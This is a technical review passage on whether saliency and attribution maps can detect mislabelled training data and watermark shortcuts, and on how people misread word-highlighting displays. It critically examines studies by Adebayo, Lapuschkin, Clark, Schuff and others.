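The first two map comparisons used a small network, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on 8,600 photos split equally between birds and dogs. When trained on clean data, it classified 94 per cent of test photos correctly.

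The network trained on sky and bamboo backgrounds learned the artifact, as it was 97 per cent accurate on pictures of the backgrounds alone. To score the attribution maps, the researchers compared them with two ideal maps. The first assigns all attribution to the background. Thirteen of the fifteen methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70 with this map, but SmoothGrad squared scored 0.063 and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, scored 0.075. The second ideal map weights the first by each method's own map of the empty background. Against this one, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad scored highest.

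Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps identify the artifact. The maps do put weight on the background, but the high scores against the second answer are weaker evidence than they appear. That comparison tests whether a method marks the background in the same way with and without an animal in front of it, and an edge detector, which uses no model, might well do so. It would help to see the maps for a network trained on ordinary backgrounds. Later experiments with watermarks extend this kind of comparison.

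To test the effect of damaged weights, the researchers randomized the layers of VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, one after another, starting from the output. Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation and several related methods gave nearly the same maps after the top layers had been randomized. This matters for wrong labels too, because the top layers turn what the network has detected into class scores. A method that ignores those layers is unlikely to show which label the network gives a photo.

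Later work has made this kind of test harder to interpret. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that resetting the upper layers leaves the lower ones working. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the reset. They also note that Integrated Gradients passes the test when the signs of its scores are kept. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the randomization tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them.

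### One photo, two labels

Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the training labels, about 860 in all, and the bird-and-dog network's test accuracy fell from 94 to 88 per cent. They then made two attribution maps for each of a set of training photos, one from a network trained with the photo's correct label and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The two maps looked alike, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99 across all the methods. The researchers concluded that feature attributions might be ineffective for identifying mislabelled examples.

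The reasoning behind this test is sound. Someone cleaning a dataset has only one map per photo, from the network trained on the faulty data. If a correct label would have produced the same map, the map can't reveal the error. Even if the maps differed, people might not be able to tell which was the bad one, so passing the test would not have shown that the maps help people find wrong labels.

The test assumes that the network learned the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was 93.2 per cent (the appendix gives 94.2). If that figure counts agreement with the recorded labels, including the flipped ones, then the network failed to learn 6.8 per cent of them. At most, all of those could be flipped labels, which would be 68 per cent of the flipped labels. When the network hasn't learned a flipped label, it still outputs "bird" for a bird labelled as a dog, and a faithful map *should* look like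 the one from the clean network. The SSIM for memorised label errors alone would be useful.

### How alike is 0.73?

The same study gives a good reason to distrust the number. In the test with unfamiliar inputs, Adebayo and colleagues used clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST to compare the maps from a network trained on clothing with those from networks trained on something else. The table gives the SSIM, then the rank correlation, averaged over 190 pictures.

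| Method | Network trained on digits | Birds and dogs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70, 0.001 | 0.70, 0.001 | 0.57, −0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69, −0.003 | 0.70, 0.002 | 0.67, −0.002 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.51 | 0.82, 0.08 | 0.80, 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.92, 0.37 | 0.93, 0.25 | 0.87, 0.03 |

For an image of a shirt, the gradient map from a network trained only on handwritten digits has an SSIM of 0.70 with the map from a network trained to recognize shirts, even though the pixel rankings in the two maps are unrelated. With VarGrad, the SSIM is above 0.9. These images differ from the birds and dogs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an SSIM of 0.73 clearly doesn't establish that two networks used an image in the same way.

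The formula for SSIM shows how this can happen. In a window where two maps have the same average and no correlation at all, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{k_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+k_2}$$

Binder and colleagues use this expression to show that very noisy maps get a low SSIM whatever the model, so a method can seem sensitive to the model just because its maps are noisy. The same expression implies that faint maps can get a high SSIM even when they are unrelated. With the usual $k_2$ of 0.0009 and scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, two unrelated maps have an SSIM of 0.01 if each varies by about 20 per cent of the scale, but 0.69 if each varies by only 1.4 per cent. One very bright pixel elsewhere in the image can set the scale and leave most of the map that faint.

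Random noise is a poor baseline for judging the SSIM of 0.73, because the noise used in earlier checks had full contrast and real maps often don't. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues measured the SSIM between real gradient maps and random ones and got about 0.0003, which makes 0.73 look very high. The later study ran a similar check for its artifact test.

The flipped-label experiment needed another control, which Adebayo and colleagues did not report: a comparison of maps from two networks trained on the same correct labels from different random starting weights. If those maps also have an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99, a wrong label changes the map no more than different starting weights do. If their SSIM is nearly always 0.99, then 0.73 is a real change, and some of the methods were responding to the label.

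*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared the saliency maps of two networks of the same design, trained separately on the same chest X-ray labels. Across eight methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the two networks' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 for collapsed lungs and from 0.27 to 0.84 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad scored lowest and XRAI highest in both cases. The paper also tested each method on a fully randomized network. A method failed if those maps resembled the originals more than the maps of randomly paired X-rays resembled each other. XRAI failed, so its maps were repeatable partly because they didn't fully depend on what the network had learned.

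Other studies of retrained networks also found that the maps can change a lot without any change in label quality. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared networks trained on different portions of a set of eye photographs for diagnosing glaucoma. For two of the network designs, the typical correlation between maps was between 0 and 0.25. Display choices also affect how similar the maps measure. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024), blurring the maps of two networks trained on separate parts of ImageNet raised their SSIM.

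Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, suggest a fixed threshold instead, counting any pair of maps with an SSIM below 0.99 as different. They base this on a scale derived from people's ratings of image quality, where 0.5 to 0.88 means "poor" similarity and 0.99 or more means "excellent". Under this threshold, most of the range in the flipped-label experiment would count as a change, which is the opposite of the published conclusion. I wouldn't use the threshold to settle the question, though, because the maps from the X-ray networks would also fall below it, and those involved no wrong labels.

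### Why a label error can leave the map unchanged

There is also a simple reason why maps might match in a task with only two classes, although this is an argument and not something the experiment tested. The network computes a single score $z$ and turns it into a probability $p$ for "bird", which leaves $1-p$ for "dog". The gradients of the two probabilities are

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial (1-p)}{\partial x} = -\,p(1-p)\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

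The gradients for "bird" and "dog" differ only in sign. Suppose a beak raises $z$ by 2 and a floppy ear lowers it by 3. The gradient for "bird" is then proportional to $(2, -3)$ and the gradient for "dog" to $(-2, 3)$. A map of absolute values shows $(2, 3)$ for both, so it highlights the beak and the ear without showing which class each one favours.

If the wrong label turned the second network into a mirror image of the first near this photo, with a score of $-z$ in place of $z$, the two networks would give opposite answers but have identical absolute-value maps. A real network is unlikely to be an exact mirror image. To memorise one wrong label, it might rely on a peculiarity of the photo, such as a twig in the corner, which would change even an absolute-value map. The argument also can't account for the whole result, because some of the methods in the experiment produce signed scores.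 With ten classes the symmetry disappears, since evidence against one breed can favour any of the other nine.

Keeping the signs of the scores would help a little. But Integrated Gradients scores sum to the change in output, so a map whose scores favour "dog" overall mostly repeats the network's prediction. Any further information has to come from where the evidence is in the image.

Ranking the training examples by influence avoids this problem because it uses the recorded labels directly. In a small trial in their appendix, Adebayo and colleagues had to check an average of 11 per cent of the training set to find mislabelled photos this way. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports a misclassified digit whose ten most harmful training examples all had flipped labels.

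### Fifty-four quality testers

For the user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80 per cent of whom had some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each question, they saw photos of four dog breeds, with the network's predicted breed and a saliency map for each photo, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They then gave a reason by picking one of four prepared answers or writing their own. The network, a ResNet-50 trained on ten breeds, was much larger than the one in the bird-and-dog tests.

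These are the median ratings that the paper gives:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Artifact in the backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Randomized labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants also rejected the model with a reset top layer and the one shown unfamiliar breeds. For the model with randomized labels, either the median reported for SmoothGrad or the appendix must be wrong. The appendix gives a mean rating of 1.31, but a median of 2 requires a mean of at least 1.5. The paper may have swapped the figures for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but participants rejected the model either way.

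They mostly did so because its predictions were wrong. For randomized labels, the reset layer and unfamiliar breeds, participants cited the predicted breed as their reason far more often than the map. For the artifact, the test photos had the same backgrounds as the training photos, so the predictions would mostly have been right, and most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. But they were much less sure what to do about the model, and some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, the artifact model even had a slightly higher mean rating than the normal one, 3.05 against 2.81.

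The study made the predictions very hard to ignore, so it is weak evidence that people ignore maps when they look for label errors. A network trained on fully randomized labels names the right one of ten breeds about a tenth of the time. Anyone who can tell the breeds apart will reject it, and the participants had a guide to them. A network trained with 10 per cent of its labels flipped would have been mostly right, as the bird-and-dog network was, and nobody tested whether the maps would have helped in that case. The question about reasons also favoured the predictions, because someone who had used both the predictions and the maps could pick only one prepared answer.

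Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dog breeds may explain why people relied on the predictions, and that people might behave differently in a task they know nothing about. This is a serious limitation for data debugging. If the person checking the data can see that a photo labelled "pug" is a Saint Bernard, they don't need a saliency map. A map would be most useful when they can't judge the label themselves, as when someone who is not a radiologist checks a chest X-ray. Even then, it has to outperform simpler signals such as the model's confidence. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports no known earlier study that tested whether explanations detect individual errors better than confidence does when a classifier moves between hospitals.

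### A network in place of the participants

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated the label-error part of the user study with a neural network in place of the participants. The network was given a dog photo with either the predicted breed or a saliency map, and was trained to tell whether the model behind the prediction or map had learned from randomized labels. It was right more than 95 per cent of the time with the predicted breed, but only 50 to 65 per cent of the time with gradient or Integrated Gradients maps, even after the researchers tried variations on its design. The researchers also looked at the maps and could not see any sign of the error. They could not recreate the artifact condition because the original code was not available.

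In the original study, human participants may have neglected useful maps because the predictions were so easy to use. That can't explain why the simulated participant did little better than chance even when it received maps without predictions. A different network, or one trained on more data, might have extracted more from the maps, so the result doesn't prove that the information is absent. Chen and colleagues also randomized all the labels, so the replication doesn't cover the milder and more common case of a few wrong ones.

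The same method gave a very different result for a fault in a spreadsheet. Chen and colleagues took census records and replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The simulated participant detected the fault every time when given the SHAP scores for 1,000 people at once, 63 per cent of the time with one person's scores, and 67 per cent with only the model's predictions. Human participants were right 67 per cent of the time when they saw the SHAP scores for 1,000 people as scatter plots, and 41 per cent with predictions alone. The fault showed up at one value of one column, so people could see it when enough explanations were shown together.

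## Whether a highlighted watermark is one the model learned

A saliency map can at least highlight an artifact such as a watermark, because the artifact takes up a visible part of the image, whereas maps may look much the same whether or not a label is wrong. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) described the best-known case, a copyright watermark on photos of horses, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*.

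### The horse watermark

They compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photos in 20 classes that had long been used as a benchmark. One was a deep network already trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the small patches in each region of an image and feeds the summaries to a linear classifier. The two models were about equally good at identifying photos of horses, with average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

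The network's layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's LRP map highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse photos had a watermark, and apparently nobody had noticed.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited some photos. Without the watermark, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the watermark barely changed the deep network's prediction or its map. These edits are much better evidence than the map alone, because they show that the watermark changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction.

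They called this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to answer questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions.

### Sorting the maps into clusters

Checking maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups:

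1. Compute an LRP map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink each map to the same small grid, here 20 by 20, by adding up the scores in each cell.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it. Record the links in a table $W$, with 1 for a link and 0 for none.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal table of the number of links each map has.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump. The number of values before the jump suggests the number of clusters, which a person then inspects.

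Suppose there are five maps, with the first three all linked to each other and the last two linked to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to two separate groups. If a stray link joins the third map to the fourth, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one zero is left, but the biggest jump still comes after the second value, so SpRAy still suggests two clusters. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$ so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

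The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps fell into four clusters: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; watermarks on upright photos; and watermarks on wide photos. Neither the raw photos nor the deep network's maps formed separate watermark clusters.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network that people had missed when inspecting its maps. The network needed square images, so the developers had padded the borders by repeating the edge pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them.

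### From clusters to cleaner data

ImageNet has too many classes for anyone to inspect the eigenvalues of each one. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) automated this step by scoring how cleanly each class's maps separate into clusters, so that a person can start with the most suspicious classes. Front and side views of a car might also form separate clusters, so someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether a cluster reflects an artifact.

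The simplest repair is to drop the affected photos and retrain, but that would remove a fifth of the horse class's examples. Anders and colleagues proposed two alternatives, one of which is to add the artifact to training images of other classes and continue training, so that the artifact no longer distinguishes one class from another.

The other changes the network without retraining it. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's hidden activations for images with the artifact from those for images without it, which gives a direction $v$ of length 1. The correction then replaces each activation vector $x$ with

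$$h(x) = x - v\,v^\top (x - z)$$

where $z$ is the average for images without the artifact. For example, if there are two activations, $v = (1, 0)$ and $z = (0.2, 1)$, an image at $(5, 3)$ moves to $(0.2, 3)$. This deletes anything else that the network encodes along $v$, so the method assumes that there is nothing else there. Anders and colleagues reported that their corrections significantly reduced the reliance on artifacts in tests that included ImageNet, photos of faces and images of skin lesions.

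### Cats and dogs with the same watermark

This whole procedure starts from a highlighted artifact, so it matters whether the map would have highlighted the artifact anyway. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the collection:

- In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark.
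- In the balanced version, half of each had it.
- In the third version, no photo had it.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts for each split. The table shows the average AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog photo a higher dog score than a random cat photo. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

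| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUROC of the networks trained on confounded data fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. The networks trained on balanced data did equally well on all three tests.

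Clark and colleagues then made maps for each test photo with and without the watermark. Their measure, relative importance on the watermark (RIW), is the average score of the pixels in the watermark area divided by the average score of all pixels:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |a_i|}$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, $W$ is the set of watermark pixels and $N$ is the number of pixels in the image. For colour images, they averaged the absolute scores of the three channels. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12 per cent, so an RIW of 1 means the watermark has 12 per cent of the total importance, and an RIW of 2 means it has 24 per cent.

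They considered five hypotheses:

- Informativeness: maps highlight the watermark because it helps predict the class, so RIW should be much higher for the confounded networks.
- Suppression: a network may use the watermark to work out what the pixels underneath looked like, even if it says nothing about the class. RIW should then be high for the balanced networks too, but not for those that never saw a watermark.
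- Novelty: maps highlight whatever was missing from the training data, so only the no-watermark networks should have a high RIW.
- Salience: maps highlight bright or sharp-edged things regardless of training, so RIW should be high for every network whenever the watermark is there.
- None of these, or a mixture.

These are the average RIW values for cat photos with the watermark. The values for dogs were mostly a little lower.

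| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Deconvolution is an older way of passing signals back through a network, Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP using gradients, and the last two rows show variants of LRP. Without the watermark, the same area had an RIW of about 1 for most methods and networks.

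Whether the photo had a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in RIW (measured by $R^2$). Whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced data explained only 2 or 3 per cent. Adding the networks trained without watermarks to the comparison raised the share explained by training, to as much as 33 per cent for one pair of settings, but only because the explanations for those networks highlighted the watermark most.

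An edge filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no network, had an RIW of 1.79 on the same cat photos, higher than any of the five methods achieved with the balanced networks.

### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with inverted colour codes, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks learned the same shortcut, with an AUROC that fell from 0.92 to 0.78. But adding the watermark now lowered RIW for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and for Integrated Gradients with the confounded and balanced networks. It still raised RIW for Deconvolution and, at least with the no-watermark networks, for LRP-αβ.

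This can happen because Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 0, scores each pixel as its value times an average slope. If the watermark brightens a pixel from 0.4 to 0.8 and the slope stays the same, the score doubles. With inverted codes, the same change takes the pixel from 0.6 to 0.2, and the score falls to a third of its original value.

The lightness study used 15,000 photos of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, coded by hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, half the animal photos were darkened and half the vehicle photos were brightened. Networks trained on this version had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar photos and 0.64 when lightness was unrelated to the class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened photos and less in darkened ones, whatever the network had learned. Deconvolution gave lightness extra importance in both kinds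 of altered photo, but only for networks trained on the confounded photos, which is what a developer would want.

### Objections to the watermark study

The figure of 2 or 3 per cent understates how much the type of training affects the maps. Clark and colleagues calculated it over all the photos, but half of them have no watermark to highlight, and whether a photo has the watermark causes most of the variation across the set. In a rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors for the watermarked cat photos alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 19 per cent of the variation for LRP-αβ, 11 per cent for Integrated Gradients and 1 per cent for Deconvolution. This is still too little to judge a network from a single map, but an average over hundreds of photos would reveal the difference for most of the methods.

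RIW also ignores the signs of the scores. The watermark was evidence for "dog" in the confounded networks' training data but favoured neither class in the balanced networks' data, so signed scores might have distinguished the two kinds of network better.

Some of the highlighting may be correct. The no-watermark networks did worse on test photos with watermarks, so the watermark must have affected their output, and a faithful map should give it some importance. It would help to know how much adding the watermark changed each network's score. RIW is a fair test of whether a highlighted feature is informative about the class, which is what someone debugging data wants to know, but it is a weaker test of faithfulness.

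The choice of methods and networks matters too. The study left out the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME, and used default settings throughout. It tested only small convolutional networks, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that other designs might behave differently. The horse study is a partial counterexample, since its deep network did not use the watermark and the network's map did not highlight it. Clark and colleagues also accept that informativeness and novelty can contribute to the scores, though they consider salience the main influence. No reply to their study seems to have been published yet.

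### When nobody knows what the artifact is

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had already found signs of the same problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted an artifact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of images for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and naming dog breeds. To confirm that a network relied on the artifact, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the artifact's class. They required a rate above 85 per cent for an "artifact network" and below 10 per cent for a normal one.

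Their detection measure is the SSIM between an artifact network's map and an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. One of their false-alarm measures makes the same comparison for a normal network looking at the same images. For the tag, the results were as follows (detection, then false alarm):

| Method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
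| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

With dog breeds, the gradient maps came closer to the ideal for the network that *ignored* the tag. The problems with SSIM apply here too, since a faint map can match a mostly blank ideal quite well. Detection scores for the blurred background were only 0.13 to 0.35, which would fit the salience hypothesis, because blurring removes edges.

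The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where someone sees only images without the artifact. It is the SSIM between the artifact network's maps and the normal network's maps for those images, and a high value means that the maps give no warning. For the tag, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75, but the other methods scored 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert anyone, but their own scale counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so for most methods the maps did differ. The measure is still weak evidence about whether a developer would notice a problem, because two normal networks might differ just as much and a developer with one network has nothing to compare it with.

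The user study is more informative. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. A random half received a warning about possible artifacts. Without the warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the artifact network a median of 3 and the normal network a 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The maps therefore made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the artifact network. The SmoothGrad group's medians were the same among those who received the warning.

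Only the group that had received the warning and saw results from TCAV rejected the artifact network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so a user has to suspect hospital tags before collecting examples of them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanations when the artifact is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be able to detect it.

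### The control to run before blaming the data

Someone who sees a highlighted watermark should first count how often it appears with each label. If it is equally common in every class, it is unlikely to be a shortcut, however brightly the map shows it. If it is much more common in one class, the next step is to add it to photos of other classes and remove it from photos that have it, then check whether the predictions change as expected. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the horse and the sports car.

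A changed prediction doesn't quite prove that the network learned the link from the data. In the study by Clark and colleagues, networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.87 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, and 0.85 when most of the watermarked photos were dogs. The watermark may have pushed their answers slightly toward "cat", even though their training data didn't link it to either animal.

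The proper control is a second network of the same design, trained on the same photos but with the watermark equally common in every class. The developer can compare how much the watermark changes the two networks' predictions, and how strongly their maps highlight it on average over several hundred photos. Networks trained without any watermarks are the wrong comparison for the maps, because they highlighted the watermark most. Training the control takes time, but it can replace the faulty network if the watermark turns out to be a shortcut.

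## How people misread highlighted words

Before a control network can show whether a highlighted watermark matters, someone has to read the map correctly. Text seems the easiest case, because each word has one score and is shaded to match it. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether readers perceive those scores accurately from the shading. The study did not examine whether the scores were faithful to a model, because a display can mislead people even if every score in it is right.

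### Rating one red word at a time

In the main experiment, 50 crowd workers each read 150 short English sentences from online reviews. Every word had a red background, deeper for higher scores. The scores supposedly showed how much each word had influenced an AI model that sorted reviews into positive and negative. For each sentence, the workers rated how important one particular word had been to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). All letters had the same width, so a word with twice as many letters had a red background twice as wide.

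The researchers drew new random scores for each worker instead of using an AI system, so "the" was as likely to be dark red as "awful". If people rate "awful" higher than "the" at the same shade, something other than the colour must cause the difference.

Two more experiments tested whether the results held in other settings. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences for a supposed fact-checking system, again with random scores. In the other, 60 new crowd workers read English reviews with Integrated Gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier. They saw 50 sentences in each of three displays, one with plain colours and two with attempted corrections.

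### Separating the colour from everything else

These ratings have no right answers, since nobody can say that a word at 60 per cent red deserves a 5. Schuff and colleagues could only ask whether words of the same shade got different ratings for reasons that shouldn't matter. They used an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, which treats each rating as a rounded version of a hidden continuous score $u$. In simplified form,

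$$u = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + b_p + c_p \times \text{colour}$$

Each $f$ is a smooth curve estimated from the data, and a flat curve means the factor has no effect. The terms $b_p$ and $c_p$ account for some participants giving higher ratings than others or responding more strongly to colour. The full model also includes interactions between pairs of factors and differences between sentences.

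The fit also estimates the values of $u$ where one rating ends and the next begins. In the main experiment, these boundaries were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22, so a $u$ of 4 means a rating of 4, and one point on the rating scale corresponds to about 2 units of $u$.

### What changed the ratings besides colour

Colour had by far the largest effect, but several other things mattered too:

- Longer words got higher ratings at the same shade, up to about eight letters, after which ratings fell again. In German they levelled off at about 15 letters. The likely reason for the rise is that a longer word has a bigger patch of red.
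- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people expect a wider range of shades in a long sentence and hold back their highest ratings.
- Ratings for the same shade rose over the course of the experiment. In English they were still rising at the 150th sentence, while in German they levelled off about halfway.
- A word seemed less important when other words in the sentence were darker. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because it was a lighter pink than the rest.
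- Words with a strong positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than neutral ones.

The effect of emotional meaning may have little to do with eyesight. One participant gave a red full stop a rating of 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important, so they had noticed the colour but didn't believe it. People have more reason to disbelieve random scores than real ones, and the effect was no longer significant when the scores came from Integrated Gradients.

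The published results show the effects of word length and sentence length only as curves, so their sizes are hard to state exactly. In the German results, the chart for colour covers roughly 10 units of $u$, and the chart for repeated exposure only about 2, including the margin of error. One rating point corresponded to between 1.3 and 2.1 units, so 150 sentences of practice shifted ratings by about a point at most. Writing a word entirely in capitals added 1.9 units, though with a wide margin of error, and a capital first letter added 0.4.

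### Corrected colours and bars

The first correction changes the colours to cancel the expected misreading. For a word with score $s$ and properties $x$ (its length, position and so on), the predicted bias is

$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ describes a neutral reference word. If $b$ is positive, people would overrate the word, so the program makes it paler. If $b$ is negative, it makes the word redder. Each change alters how the other words rank, so the program goes through the sentence many times in ever smaller steps. In most of the published examples this removed over 80 per cent of the predicted bias, but the prediction came from the same model that guided the correction.

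The second correction replaces the colours with a bar for each word. The bars have a fixed top and bottom and are separate from the text, so a word's length doesn't affect the size of its bar.

The table shows which factors still had a significant effect on ratings when the 60 crowd workers used the three displays.

| Factor | Plain colours | Corrected colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | No |
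| Sentence length | No | Yes | No |
| Repeated exposure | No | No | Yes |
| Rank among the sentence's scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional meaning | No | Yes | No |

Bars reduced the effect of word length on how people judged a word's importance, as intended. Schuff and colleagues had also expected bars to stop people from judging words relative to each other, but the bars did not do this.

The colour correction did worse. Schuff and colleagues credit it with removing the effect of repeated exposure, but that effect wasn't significant with plain colours in this experiment either, so there is little evidence that the correction removed anything. Word length still affected ratings, though the curve had a different shape, and sentence length now affected them too, which it hadn't before. One possible cause is the reference word, which came from a random search for a context with a middling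 predicted rating. It was 24.6 letters long, but the researchers had excluded words of 20 letters or more before fitting the model, so the correction compared every word with one longer than any used to fit the model.

### "New" and "York"

Readers also take in words as phrases, so if a display scores "New" and "York" separately, the colour of one may affect how people read the other. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking system. They analysed ratings from 64 crowd workers who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a real language model. They counted two words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit and appeared together unusually often in Wikipedia, like "ice hockey".

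The experiment also shows which of the earlier effects hold up. This table covers plain colours only.

| Factor | Reviews, random scores | German, random scores | Reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated exposure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
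| Rank among the sentence's scores | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Word length was the only factor that had an effect every time. The "no" results for Integrated Gradients are weaker evidence than the other results from reviews, because that column is based on about 3,000 ratings and the first column on about 7,500. Jacovi and colleagues write that they also reproduced the effect of capital letters with SHAP scores, but their appendix gives a p-value of 0.71 for it.

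With random scores, neighbouring words affected ratings in two opposite ways. When the word on the left belonged to the same phrase, its colour pulled the rating in the same direction, an effect psychologists call assimilation. For example, a dark "New" made a medium-red "York" seem more important, and a pale "New" made it seem less important. An unrelated neighbour on either side had a contrast effect, so a word seemed more important next to a pale neighbour and less important next to a dark one. A right-hand neighbour in the same phrase had no detectable effect.

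With SHAP scores, only the right-hand neighbour in the same phrase had a significant effect, producing assimilation for pale words and contrast for medium ones. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because SHAP scores within a sentence depend on each other, but it could also be chance. Two of the three significant results with random scores were only just below the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049), although the patterns were similar under other definitions of a phrase. It seems fairly safe to say that neighbours matter, but much less safe to say in which direction for a particular display.

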